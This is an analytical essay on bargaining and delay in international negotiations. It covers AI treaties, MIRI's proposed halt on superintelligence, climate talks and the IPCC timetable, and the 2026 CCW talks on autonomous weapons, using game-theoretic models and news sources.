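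The EU accepted a narrower treaty to get other countries to take part, but so far this has produced mostly signatures rather than ratifications. The United States signed in September 2024, but Hoxtell considers it highly unlikely to ratify under President Trump. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, the latest from June 2026, and a single ratification, by the EU itself. The treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, including three from Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so its ratification does not count toward those three.

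The treaty's scope has narrowed more in some places than in others. Norway has declared that it will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private actors, and the EU will do so through the AI Act. Ukraine has chosen to take "other appropriate measures". So the weaker wording matters least in the EU, where companies already face binding rules, and most in countries without such rules. The weaker wording will also outlast the American government whose signature it was meant to secure. A negotiator who gives up permanent wording for a signature should probably value that signature less the more likely it is that the next government won't ratify.

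### Asking for a halt to superintelligence

The most extreme proposal in AI diplomacy comes from outside governments. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a draft treaty to stop work toward AI that is much more capable than humans at every mental task. The institute, an American non-profit, thinks such a system would probably cause human extinction.

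The proposed treaty would ban any new training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the ban would rule out training a new model with even a third as much computation. People could keep using existing systems. The treaty would also restrict research on better algorithms and require owners of more than 16 advanced AI chips (or their equivalent), worth about $500,000 in 2025, to keep them in monitored facilities. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and the halt might last for decades.

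Scher and colleagues admit that there is no political will for such an agreement and that the agreement would require the United States to give up its lead in AI. They offer it as an end goal, to be reached in stages. They argue that milder measures would not be enough. A pause by the United States alone would last only until a Chinese company caught up, after perhaps six months, and a pause by both countries without wider enforcement might gain a couple of years.

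Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, makes a similar case in Persuasion. He calls an international prohibition "the only solution" and points to support from people as different as Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. So the main advocates of the halt want it as the outcome, not as an opening bid, because they think a moderate treaty would fail to prevent the disaster.

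A demand to halt AI development could affect the chances of a moderate treaty. Optimists argue that it makes lesser limits, such as compulsory testing or a register of large training runs, look reasonable by comparison. Robert Cialdini and colleagues found a similar effect in 1975, when they asked students to chaperone young offenders on a trip to the zoo. About 17 per cent agreed when that was the only request. Half agreed if they had first refused to spend two hours a week as a counsellor for at least two years. Later studies have replicated the finding. But in that experiment the same person made both requests and appeared to be making a concession. Advocates of a halt have made no concession, and most proposals for moderate limits come from other people.

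Social movements with a radical wing offer a closer comparison. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) found in *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* that a radical group could raise support for moderates in the same movement. The effect came from the radicals' tactics, such as damaging property, rather than the extent of their demands. This is fairly direct evidence against the idea that an ambitious demand helps moderates on its own, although the subjects were members of the public, not governments.

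The pessimistic argument is that demanding a halt gives opponents a reason to refuse smaller steps. Suppose a government would gain 5 units from a register of AI chips and lose 40 from a halt. It should refuse the register if it thinks that agreeing to it raises the chance of a halt by more than 12.5 percentage points. A staged plan makes this fear more reasonable, because its early stages are meant to lead to the later ones. Opponents can also cite the plan insincerely, much as Republicans used Powell's amendment.

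The same arithmetic can favour a moderate treaty. If the register would leave the government 3 units worse off but reduce the chance of a halt by more than 7.5 percentage points, perhaps by satisfying public opinion, the government should accept it. Its decision therefore depends largely on whether it sees moderate limits as a step toward a halt or as a substitute for one. Those who want only the moderate limits have an interest in presenting them as a substitute, which those who want a halt can't honestly do.

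The history of nuclear testing gives some support to both arguments. From 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated over a complete ban but could not agree on inspections. By early 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union would allow three. That summer the three countries settled for banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect without inspectors. Pursuing a complete ban had kept the talks going and left a smaller agreement within reach. But underground testing continued for decades, as advocates of a complete ban would have feared.

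So far, there is little evidence that proposals for a halt have moved governments either way. The United States refused the Paris summit declaration in February 2025, which contained nothing like a halt, and signed the much weaker New Delhi text a year later, after the public campaign for a prohibition had begun. Both decisions can be explained without the campaign. The pessimists' mechanism still seems the stronger one for now, because a government that already dislikes international limits can use the proposal as an excuse without giving anything up, while nobody in the talks has had to offer anything to avoid a halt. That could change if a major power adopted the demand and could show, as the Americans did in Strasbourg, that its position at home left it little room to accept less.

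## When delay is the aim

A government can also stall without making an extreme demand. If it is holding out for better terms, it will settle once the others have conceded enough, but no realistic offer will satisfy a government that would rather have no agreement.

### Holding out for better terms

The war of attrition model, which Abreu and Gul applied to stubborn bargainers, comes from biology. John Maynard Smith devised it in 1974 to explain why animals competing for food or a mate often display at each other for a long time instead of fighting. In treaty talks, the prize for outlasting the other side is the gain from getting one's own terms instead of theirs.

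Let the prize be worth v to each side, and let each month of holding out cost c. Suppose A expects B to give in at a rate of h per month. By waiting a short time dt, A pays c·dt and wins v with probability h·dt. If hv is greater than c, A should keep waiting, and if it is smaller, A should give in now. A is willing to do either only when

h = c/v.

The same reasoning applies to B, so each side gives in at random at a rate of c/v. The contest therefore ends at the combined rate of 2c/v and lasts v/(2c) on average.

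With v = 12 and c = 1, each side has about an 8 per cent chance of giving in during any month, and the contest lasts six months on average. If each side loses only 0.25 a month by holding out, the average rises to two years, and the chance of a stalemate lasting more than a year rises from 14 to 61 per cent. The lower monthly losses don't leave the parties better off, because in both cases each side loses 6 units on average, and together they lose as much as the prize is worth.

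The time already spent in a stalemate does not change how much longer it can be expected to last. After five months in the first example, the two sides can still expect six more. The model also has equilibria in which one side gives in on the first day because both expect it to, so delay arises only when neither side is sure which will give in.

When there are more than two parties, each may be waiting for another to do something burdensome that would benefit them all. *Dragon-slaying and ballroom dancing* (Bliss and Nalebuff, 1984) analyses groups in which one member must do something that everyone wants done, such as killing a dragon, and each member knows only how burdensome the task would be for itself. The member with the lightest burden acts first, but only after waiting to see whether someone else will.

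In treaty talks, some government may have to confront a blocking state. Suppose the one that does so loses 12 units, and every government loses 1 unit a month until then. The average wait is six months with two governments and almost eleven with ten. But when some governments would lose more than others by confronting the state, a larger group is more likely to include one that would lose little. If those losses are spread evenly between zero and the full benefit of the confrontation, and every government discounts the future by 10 per cent a year, the expected wait falls from five years with two governments to one year with ten.

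### Why lasting agreements are harder to reach

Better terms are usually worth more the longer an agreement lasts. Suppose they bring 1 unit of benefit a month, a party loses 1 unit for each month it holds out, and nobody discounts the future. For a one-year agreement, the better terms are worth 12 units and the expected delay is six months. For a ten-year agreement, they are worth 120 units and the expected delay is five years.

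Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, combined this effect with the problem of enforcement. In his model, two states first fight a war of attrition over which of two deals to adopt, then repeatedly choose whether to honour the deal they adopted.

Earlier theorists argued that states cooperate more easily when they care about the future, because cheating now brings retaliation later. Fearon agrees when it comes to enforcement. Suppose a state gains 0.5 units a year by keeping a deal. If it cheats, it gains 2 a year until the other side finds out, then loses 1 a year after the deal collapses. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, the state will keep the deal as long as the other side would discover cheating within about seven years. At a discount rate of 50 per cent, the other side would have to discover it within 17 months.

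Patient leaders value better terms more and mind delay less, so both sides hold out longer. In one of Fearon's examples, agreement takes a year on average when leaders discount the future by 10 per cent a year. At 2 per cent, the same formula gives five years.

In the basic model, raising B's costs has the odd effect of making A give in sooner, because A gives in at the rate that keeps B willing to wait. Fearon also analyses a version in which each state knows only its own costs, and there the state that suffers less without a deal holds out longer and wins.

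If states expect that nobody could enforce a deal, they have no reason to bargain seriously. Fearon predicts that they will discuss how to monitor each other, sign something vague, or not negotiate at all. The AI summits' voluntary declarations fit the prediction of vague agreements quite well, and the US–China dialogue on testing advanced models might develop into talks about monitoring.

Fearon's historical evidence is suggestive. In the world trade talks of the 1960s, the main concessions came just before the American negotiators' authority from Congress ran out. In 1955 John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, argued that the Soviet economy could not keep up an arms race indefinitely, so the United States should not give up its bargaining power for little in return. Fearon does not present these cases as a full test because he could not measure how heavily leaders discounted the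 future.

A more serious objection is that the model allows only two deals. If the parties can compromise between them, theory does not settle whether patience prolongs the talks, and in Rubinstein's model they agree at once however patient they are. Treaty drafts allow many compromises, so these examples probably overstate the delays. It still seems plausible that governments would argue less over a three-year agreement than over a permanent one, although they would have less reason to keep the shorter one.

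### When a party does not want a deal

The war of attrition assumes that a state loses something by holding out. If a state loses nothing from another month without an agreement, c is zero and it never has a reason to give in. If its position improves each month by more than it loses from the talks, c is in effect negative and it gains by waiting. A state that expects to be further ahead in AI next year may be in this position.

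The other side can end the contest by conceding at once only if the reluctant state prefers the terms on offer to no deal. Suppose a government earns 2 units a month while there is no agreement and spends 0.1 a month on the talks. Eighteen months of delay are worth about 34 units to it, even if everyone then adopts the agreement it was resisting. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a month, the others would have to offer it about 190 units to give up delaying for good, and they may not have anything worth that much to offer.

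### Saudi Arabia in the climate talks

Depledge (2008) argued in *Striving for No* that Saudi Arabia had joined the UN climate talks to obstruct an agreement, whereas scholars usually assume that negotiators want some kind of agreement. *Decades of Systematic Obstructionism* (Depledge, De Pryck and Roberts, 2023) updated the record.

Saudi Arabia's motive for delay is fairly clear. Oil and gas account for half of its GDP and 70 per cent of its export income, and energy ministry officials dominate its delegation. Morten Flisnes, whose study Depledge and colleagues cite, wrote that "the more they postpone, the more they earn". Climate Action Network's *Saudi Arabia, Wikileaks and Climate Diplomacy* (2010) quotes a leaked cable in which the American ambassador reported that Saudi officials feared a treaty would greatly reduce their income. Such private evidence is rare, although the quoted passage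 shows only that officials were worried, not that they planned to delay.

Saudi Arabia won its most lasting advantage in the early 1990s, when governments were writing the rules. It and its allies in OPEC, the oil exporters' group, refused to accept any form of majority voting. Governments still have not agreed on a voting rule, so almost every substantive decision needs consensus.

Depledge and colleagues describe how Saudi delegates used procedure to take up time. They complained about late meetings, overlapping meetings and missing translations, and disputed whether subjects were on the agenda. In 2020 they opposed holding any negotiations online during the pandemic. A year later, in Glasgow, they argued that the conference could not discuss its main decision because that decision was not an agenda item.

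Saudi delegates also demanded "parallel progress", holding up one subject until another advanced. The other subject was often the harm that climate policy might do to oil exporters, which became the fourth most discussed substantive issue in the climate talks. Sometimes the delegates blocked a text and left the room. Flisnes counted 45 acts of obstruction in open meetings between 2012 and 2018 but warned that their effects varied widely, since repeating a speech wastes less time than refusing to negotiate.

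Talks on emissions from international aviation and shipping made almost no progress in 30 years. Poor countries also waited longer for help adapting to climate change, because Saudi Arabia tied their needs to its own demand for support that donors did not want to pay for. But obstruction has often failed. In 1995 Saudi Arabia could not keep a sentence about human influence on the climate out of a major scientific report, and in 2015 it could not keep the 1.5°C target out of the Paris Agreement. Progress was also slow because rich countries broke promises and the United States and China quarrelled.

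Other governments gained from Saudi objections without having to make them. Depledge and colleagues note that the United States and other oil exporters often benefited, and that Saudi delegates tended to stay quiet when something else was already slowing the talks. This resembles Bliss and Nalebuff's waiting game, except that the shared benefit is delay and whoever provides it takes the blame. Governments that want delay can leave the objecting to whichever of them minds the blame least. Depledge and colleagues think Saudi Arabia does not care about its reputation in the talks. The leaked cable suggests the country did care somewhat, since it reported that the king was sensitive about Saudi Arabia being singled out as "the bad actor".

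### Who caused the failure in Antalya?

The climate conference in Antalya in November 2026 was the longest ever, and the first since 2009 to end without a political agreement. *Saudi Arabia's influence loomed large over failed COP31 deal* (Volcovici and McFarlane, 2026) reported that negotiators from several regions blamed the failure mainly on Saudi resistance to language on fossil fuels. AFP's *COP31 fails to agree climate deal in chaotic finale* quoted a Saudi negotiator, speaking for the Arab Group, as saying that climate change required "all solutions on the table".

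But the EU, Britain and several vulnerable countries, not Saudi Arabia, rejected the final text because it lacked a clear reference to curbing fossil fuels, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) blamed the EU for threatening to walk out. They wrote for Third World Network, which is sympathetic to developing countries' positions, and relied heavily on unnamed sources for their account of the private meetings.

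Both accounts may be largely right. The EU used the threat of failure to try to get a stronger text, which is brinkmanship. Saudi Arabia had less to fear from failure and could wait. Countries also lost little by waiting, because under the conference's draft rules unfinished items go onto the next year's agenda automatically.

### Telling stalling from honest disagreement

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews climate science for 195 governments. The scientists in charge want to finish its next three main reports by September 2028, in time for a review of the Paris Agreement that November. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya want more time. The dispute is a good test because these governments have very different interests but are asking for the same delay.

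Governments have argued for nearly three years over the timetable for the IPCC's reports, though such timetables normally take minutes to approve (Reuters, *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body*, 2026). In October they failed to agree for the sixth time running. On 4 December they approved a budget but put off the timetable again (Basu, *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*, 2026).

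Lisa Schipper, an IPCC editor, told Reuters that some countries were using the debate over delaying an IPCC report as a "stalling tactic". Russia's economy ministry said that describing the dispute as a confrontation with oil producers was a "deliberate misrepresentation". Schipper's explanation is hard to apply to Kenya, which gets 90 per cent of its electricity from renewable sources and whose representative said that scientists in developing countries often have to do IPCC work on top of their regular jobs, according to allAfrica's *Kenya Says IPCC Report Delay Debate Is About Capacity, Not Politics*. A request for delay is therefore poor evidence of stalling by itself. Other delegations have to look at how a government behaves, but an honest government can show all the usual signs of stalling.

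| Sign of stalling | Why a staller might show it | Who else might show it |
|---|---|---|
| Its objections have little to do with its interests | Any objection takes up time | A government defending a principle or helping an ally |
| It raises new objections once others have met the old ones | It wants the argument to continue | A small delegation still studying the text |
| It refuses any timetable | A date would limit the delay | A government waiting for an election or a court ruling |
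| It objects only when talks are moving | Slow talks need no help | A government that objects only to texts likely to pass |
| It blocks the same subject in several forums | It wants the subject off every agenda | A government with a consistent, openly stated policy |

Saudi complaints about translation and overlapping meetings show the first sign, since these problems mostly hurt small delegations and the Saudi delegation is skilled and well organised. The complaints would be more suspicious if Saudi delegates accepted late meetings on subjects they cared about. Depledge and colleagues say the objections were opportunistic, but Flisnes's count would be more informative beside a similar count for other governments. A reputation for obstruction is weak evidence, because campaigners accuse so many countries of it. *Obstruction in the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (2025)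 lists the winners of the campaigners' mocking "Fossil of the Day" award, and the 2015 winners included Norway, Denmark and the EU as well as Saudi Arabia.

Saudi demands have also changed. In the 1990s the country wanted compensation for lost oil revenue. It then wanted help to diversify its economy and, more recently, support for capturing carbon. This is weaker evidence of deliberate delay than it may seem, because other governments had not met the first demand when Saudi Arabia moved on to the second, and the climate debate changed over those decades.

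The governments that want later IPCC reports pass the timetable test because they have named dates. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists four options from the October meeting, the slowest of which would finish in July 2029, ten months after the scientists' own plan. But a party that names a date can still stall by choosing one just after the decision it wants to influence.

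Saudi Arabia's record in other forums is more informative. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *COP30 and Beyond* reports that the country has pushed to keep the energy transition out of at least five global negotiations. This is strong evidence that it wants no agreement on the subject, but a government can oppose an agreement openly and sincerely.

Several weak signs can together be strong evidence of stalling. Suppose 20 per cent of governments that object to a text are stalling, and a certain sign appears in 80 per cent of stallers and 30 per cent of the rest. One such sign raises the probability of stalling to 40 per cent, and three such signs, if independent, raise it to 83 per cent. In practice the signs are not independent, because one innocent cause can produce several of them. A delegation with too few staff, for example, may raise objections late, ask for translations and resist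 a timetable.

A better test is to offer a remedy for the stated problem. At the October meeting, Zambia suggested that the IPCC could keep to 2028 if it avoided overlapping reviews and gave developing countries more support, according to Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026). A government whose real problem is capacity should be willing to discuss this, while one that wants delay will probably look for another objection. But a refusal would not prove bad faith, because poor countries have heard many promises of money that never came and may reasonably want to see the support before accepting the date.

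### When more time improves a text

Some delay is justified. Fearon himself lists innocent reasons for long talks, including complicated subjects, scientific disagreement and the time leaders need to win support at home. Haste can also favour large delegations, as it did on the last day of the Geneva weapons talks.

The IPCC's critics make a similar case. Bomzan describes a schedule of less than three years as unprecedented, and Kenya's Joyce Kimutai told Reuters that a very fast process "wouldn't be inclusive". But a delay would leave negotiators in 2028 relying on reports from 2021 and 2022. Still, the 2028 date is less useful than its supporters suggest, because the technical part of the Paris review ends that June, when only the first of the three reports would be ready even under the fastest options. All three would be available to ministers in November.

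More drafting time is easier to justify when the agreement will last longer. Suppose an agreement would be worth 10 units a year, and one more year of drafting would raise that to 11.5. If it will stay in force for ten years from adoption, the extra year loses 10 units and gains 15. If it will last only three years, the extra year still loses 10 but gains only 4.5. By Fearon's reasoning, governments also gain more by holding out for better terms when an agreement will last longer. The treaties that benefit most from careful drafting therefore also give governments the most reason to stall. A request for another year is easier to trust if it specifies the work to be done and a date for finishing it.

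## One country's veto: the talks on autonomous weapons

Most of the CCW's 128 parties wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons in November 2026, but a few military powers did not. Those few would probably have lost a majority vote, so the consensus rule's effect on bargaining explains much of the outcome.

### What 128 vetoes do to a text

If each of the 128 parties independently had a 1 per cent chance of blocking a text, the chance that none of them blocked it would be 0.99¹²⁸, or about 28 per cent. If each party's chance of blocking were 0.1 per cent, the text would have an 88 per cent chance of passing. At 5 per cent, it would have about a 1 in 700 chance.

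Governments do not decide independently, however, because they consult their allies and often share objections. If the 128 acted as ten blocs, each with a 1 per cent chance of blocking, the text would have a 90 per cent chance of passing. Some governments are also more likely to block than others. Suppose one would block with a probability of 60 per cent and each of the other 127 with a probability of 0.1 per cent. The chance of agreement is then 35 per cent. Halving the reluctant government's probability of blocking raises the chance of agreement to 62 per cent, while eliminating the risk from all the others raises it only to 40 per cent. Diplomats therefore have good reason to spend the last night of a conference negotiating with the most reluctant delegation.

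The calculation also treats the text as fixed, but a chair can keep removing whatever somebody would block until nobody objects. The veto then produces weak texts more often than failed conferences. In a 1980 book on north-east Atlantic fisheries, the Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal called this the law of the least ambitious programme. If every significant party must agree, and they judge a measure only on its own merits, they will go no further than the least enthusiastic party will accept. For example, if 127 governments would accept anything up to 8 on a strictness scale from 0 to 10, and one would accept nothing above 2, the text ends up at 2.

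Underdal's conditions also show two ways to escape his law. The more ambitious parties can offer the reluctant one something it wants on another subject, or they can go ahead without it. The first approach worked in the EU in 2023, when governments accepted duties on foundation models as part of legislation they otherwise wanted. The CCW deals only with weapons, so its members have much less to trade.

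### The advantage of agreeing last

A veto is most valuable to whoever uses it last. In *Delay in Multilateral Bargaining under Complete Information* (2000), the economist Hongbin Cai studied a bargainer who needs every member of a group to agree and negotiates with them one at a time. A railway company buying land from several farmers is in this position, because its line is worthless until the company owns every plot.

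Suppose the finished line is worth 100, the company can't recover what it has already paid, and each farmer gets half of whatever the company still stands to gain. With two farmers, the company gains 100 by signing the last one, who therefore gets 50. That leaves the company only 50 to gain from signing the first farmer, who gets 25. With five farmers, the last still gets 50 but the first gets about 3, so every farmer would like the others to sell first. Cai found that this can lead to long delays even when everyone knows what everyone else wants, and that the possible delays get longer as the group grows.

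Delegates can partly protect themselves by agreeing that nothing is final until everything is, but they rarely recover a paragraph they have given up. A government that objects late therefore bargains over a text from which other governments have already removed whatever they opposed.

### Unanimity in the laboratory

Luis Miller and Christoph Vanberg tested majority and unanimity rules in a game in which a randomly chosen group member proposes how to divide some money. If the proposal fails, the money shrinks and someone else may propose. *Decision Costs in Legislative Bargaining* (2013) used groups of three and found that proposals failed more often under unanimity. *Group Size and Decision Rules in Legislative Bargaining* (2015) compared groups of three and seven. Unanimity and larger groups were both associated with longer delays, though unanimity also produced more equal divisions.

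Much of the delay comes from the number of people who must agree. Suppose that each person refuses a reasonable offer one time in ten, and that a proposer under majority rule makes offers only to the people whose votes are needed. In a group of three, the proposal passes 90 per cent of the time under majority rule and 81 per cent under unanimity. In a group of seven, it passes 73 per cent of the time under majority rule and 53 per cent under unanimity.

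The voting rule also changes who does well. Miller, Maria Montero and Vanberg (2018) studied bargaining in which the players would get different payoffs if the talks broke down. Their theory predicts that a player with a better fallback gets a larger share under unanimity but can get a smaller one under majority rule. Their experiments supported both predictions. For example, suppose A, B and C are dividing 100 and have time for only one proposal. Without a deal, A would get 40 and the others 10 each. If B proposes under unanimity, it must give A 40 and C 10. Under majority rule B needs only one other vote, so it gives C 10, keeps 90 and leaves A with nothing.

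A military power that is content without a treaty is in A's position. But unlike a player in the laboratory, who must accept the result of the vote, a state that loses a vote on a treaty can refuse to join it.

### The case for unanimity

The best defence of unanimity rests on this freedom to refuse. Giovanni Maggi and Massimo Morelli pointed out in *Self-Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (2006) that nobody can force a sovereign state to obey a vote it has lost. It will comply only if the organisation's future decisions are worth more to it than what it loses by complying now.

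Suppose membership is worth 1 unit a year from next year onwards. With a discount factor of 0.9, future membership is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9 units. An outvoted state will therefore comply with a decision that leaves it 5 units worse off, but ignore one that leaves it 20 units worse off. If members expect to ignore many of the votes they lose, they may do better with a rule that produces only decisions everyone will carry out. Maggi and Morelli found that unanimity is the best rule in a wide range of cases.

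A government at war probably values its drones far more than its membership of the CCW, so the argument seems to support the convention's practice of deciding by consensus. But Russia could stay out of a protocol on autonomous weapons, so disobedience would hardly be a problem.

Defenders of consensus can answer that such a protocol would also achieve little. After an earlier conference failed in 2021, diplomats warned that a ban would do little if only countries that made no autonomous weapons accepted it, according to Anews' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021). In 2019 Vladimir Ermakov, a senior Russian Foreign Ministry official, defended the consensus rule, saying it kept a balance between legitimate national security and humanitarian concerns, which he called often contrived, RIA Novosti reported.

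The strength of the diplomats' argument depends on how states outside a treaty behave. Suppose a strict treaty would prevent half the harm from its members' weapons, but its members own only a fifth of all the weapons, so it prevents 10 per cent of the total harm. A weak agreement that includes everyone and prevents 15 per cent is better. But if the strict treaty leads outsiders to show even an eighth of the restraint that members show, it also prevents 15 per cent. Outsiders do sometimes respond to treaties. The United States never joined the 1997 treaty against landmines, but over time it stopped deploying them and reduced its stockpiles, according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026).

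Consensus has also produced bans, as in 1995, when the CCW's parties agreed to prohibit blinding laser weapons. They have adopted only one new protocol since the 1990s, in 2003, and it mainly concerns clearing up unexploded munitions after a war.

### From 2014 to the last vote in New York

Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren't Waiting* dates the first serious discussions of autonomous weapons in the CCW to 2014, when most people still regarded such weapons as science fiction. The 2016 review conference set up the group of government experts, according to the *Final report* (2025) published by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA.

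At the annual meeting in November 2018, governments argued until 11:55 on Friday night. They extended the talks with no clear objective and less meeting time than before, according to a campaigners' press release reprinted in the Future of Life Institute's *Handful of Countries* (2018). A year later they adopted eleven guiding principles, including one that people remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because nobody can transfer that responsibility to a machine.

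Supporters of a treaty put their hopes in the next review conference, in December 2021. By then 40 countries wanted new law. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) mainly blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel for preventing negotiations. The United States proposed spending two years on a voluntary code of conduct, but the proposal attracted little support. The conference agreed only to hold ten days of talks in 2022, if there was money, to "consider proposals and elaborate … possible measures". Klare's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* (2022) described the outcome as inconclusive after eight years of talks.

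In November 2023 the parties lost a day of a three-day meeting to a dispute over observers, then gave the experts until 2026 to draft elements of an instrument. A few weeks earlier, 164 states had backed the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* described the long mandate as an attempt to keep serious work out of the Assembly, where the military powers have no veto. The timing fits this accusation, but the campaigners offered no direct evidence of the motive. If that was the plan, it only partly worked, since the Assembly kept passing resolutions and the experts eventually produced a text.

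Russia's objections to observers had made the 2024 meeting informal. A year later, the parties avoided a repeat by conducting almost no business. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* records that the November 2025 meeting lasted 31 minutes. Uganda's representative had agreed to preside on the understanding that the meeting would be short. Delegates skipped the general debate, fixed the dates for 2026 and adopted their report. The parties could hardly meet, but they kept the process alive because none of them wanted to be responsible for ending it.

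The experts finished their diluted report in September 2026, and in October the General Assembly's disarmament committee called for negotiations by 163 votes to 5. The Straits Times listed the opponents as the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. Only Russia, Belarus and North Korea had voted against the Assembly's resolution of December 2024. China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among the nine states that abstained in October. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a researcher at the French Institute of International Relations, described China's position as "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

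### Five days and a night in Geneva

Delegates arrived at the review conference on 16 November with very different plans for the talks.

| Who proposed it | Time allowed | Legal force of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | One year | Binding |
| Julien Thöni, the conference's Swiss president | Two years | Binding |
| United States | Five years | Non-binding |

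The International Committee of the Red Cross and the main campaign groups also wanted binding rules within a year. France and others suggested combining binding and non-binding measures, according to the Ukrainian outlet Inshe TV, citing Euronews. The president's plan appears in *Armele autonome, în centrul reuniunii ONU la Geneva* (Moise, 2026), which summarizes Reuters' reporting.

According to the same summary, a Western diplomat had told Reuters before Monday's dispute that Moscow intended to contest the EU's right to speak as an observer. Russia then refused to accept any agenda that let observers speak before the end of the session. No other state supported this demand, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*.

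Without an agenda, the delegates could hold only informal consultations, although they could still put a mandate into the conference's final document, according to the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk. The Greek site InfoCom cited diplomats who said the delegates lost some formal sessions to the dispute. The delegates also never reviewed how well states were carrying out the convention's existing rules, which is one purpose of a review conference. Anews reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said this was especially disappointing when conflicts and civilian casualties were increasing.

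On Thursday Russia repeatedly demanded changes to the draft final report, some in passages unrelated to the main dispute. One delegation can propose a small change in a minute, but the 127 others may need an hour to consider it. Yet a diplomat told AFP that the parties were very close to agreeing to negotiate something on autonomous weapons, and that only one delegation was still actively resisting.

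The conference was due to end on Friday evening. The delegates had to leave their hall to make way for the opening of a world chess championship, and they continued behind closed doors in a smaller room. The UN announced private consultations with the parties on the experts' next mandate. Diario Libre's *Se alarga la reunión de la ONU sobre "robots asesinos"* (2026) described delegates crowding around their Russian colleague before midnight, during a break meant to be short. Later, fifteen representatives talked in low voices on a staircase.

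By then, states that were not parties to the convention had been shut out. Egypt, which has signed the convention but never ratified it, was so angry about the exclusions that its delegation shouted at the president, according to The Guardian's account as relayed in Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*. Russia had asked on Monday for observers to speak last, and on the decisive night they did not speak. This was not necessarily a concession to Moscow, because the parties might well have met privately anyway, as negotiators usually do at that stage.

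The negotiators spent hours overnight on a few words. At 4.30 on Saturday morning they announced a compromise, according to KIOS's *Killer robots* (2026). A diplomat from a country that wanted new legal rules called the result "disappointing" but said it could have been much worse.

### What it means to "elaborate" an instrument

Thöni told AFP that "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", according to the AFP report on Boursorama, *Accord à la conférence de l'ONU vers un possible encadrement international*. (Some English reports gave the new verb as "develop".) The group of experts now has two years to elaborate an instrument by consensus. It must also recommend the instrument's legal status, and a binding protocol is one possibility.

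Campaigners called this mandate watered-down, and it is certainly weaker than what most states wanted. It still goes further than the earlier mandates, because the experts must now produce the instrument itself. In 2021 the parties had agreed to elaborate "possible measures". In 2023 they told the experts to formulate elements of an instrument, along with "other possible measures", according to the summary in Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026*.

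The disputed verb in the CCW's mandate matters less than the noun. In 2019, on a Russian proposal, the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a "convention" against cybercrime, and that committee produced a binding treaty. The CCW's mandate instead says "instrument", which can mean a treaty or a set of recommendations.

The timetable followed the president's proposal exactly. Washington accepted two years instead of five, and the seven countries accepted two instead of one. This fits the idea that the chair's draft is the most likely anchor in treaty talks. The president's draft had no such effect on legal force, and the parties postponed that decision.

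Postponement suited the opponents of a treaty better than its supporters. The experts must work by consensus, so Russia and the United States can each block a recommendation for a binding protocol, and can block the protocol again when the parties consider it. Nakamitsu was right to say that the path to a binding instrument was "still open", but an agreement still requires the consent of the same governments as before.

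### Who opposed binding rules?

News reports from the conference differ on where countries stood on binding rules, especially France and Germany. WGCU listed both among at least 50 countries demanding a strict timetable for such rules. The Guardian, as relayed by Antena 3 and the Ukrainian agency RBC-Ukraine, listed them with Britain, South Korea, Japan and Turkey as opponents of new binding law. It also reported that European and NATO states supported a new protocol or were open to one, which is hard to reconcile with that list.

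Reuters' account, as Moise summarizes it, resolves most of the conflict. Britain, France and Germany wanted to negotiate an instrument but had not decided in advance whether it should be binding. A reporter would therefore have counted them as supporters if the question was whether to negotiate, but as opponents if it was whether to adopt a binding mandate. France's proposal for a mix of binding and non-binding measures is consistent with this account.

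| Government | Most likely position in November 2026 | Agreement among the accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Russia, United States, Israel | Against binding rules | Full |
| India | Against binding rules | Few mention it, but it took the same position in 2021 |
| Britain | For negotiations, doubtful about binding rules | Partial |
| South Korea, Japan, Turkey | Doubtful about binding rules, or opposed to them | Good |
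| France, Germany | For negotiations, with legal force left open | Poor |
| China | Open to a protocol, without committing itself | Partial |

The totals probably also differ because they measure support for different things. The 163 votes in New York were for a call to negotiate, and some came from states outside the CCW. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The figure of 50 refers to support for a strict timetable. Campaigners can truthfully say that a large majority wanted a treaty, but fewer governments had committed to finishing one within a year.

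### The reasons for resisting

Konstantin Vorontsov of the Russian Foreign Ministry repeated at the conference that existing law needed no additions, Kommersant reported. He wanted further work on terminology, on how the law applies and on ensuring human control. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told the newspaper that Russia opposed premature prohibitions but not rules as such. He said Moscow feared that a ban aimed at "killer robots" would also cover highly automated systems that armies already use. He thought governments should settle what they were regulating before setting a date for signing.

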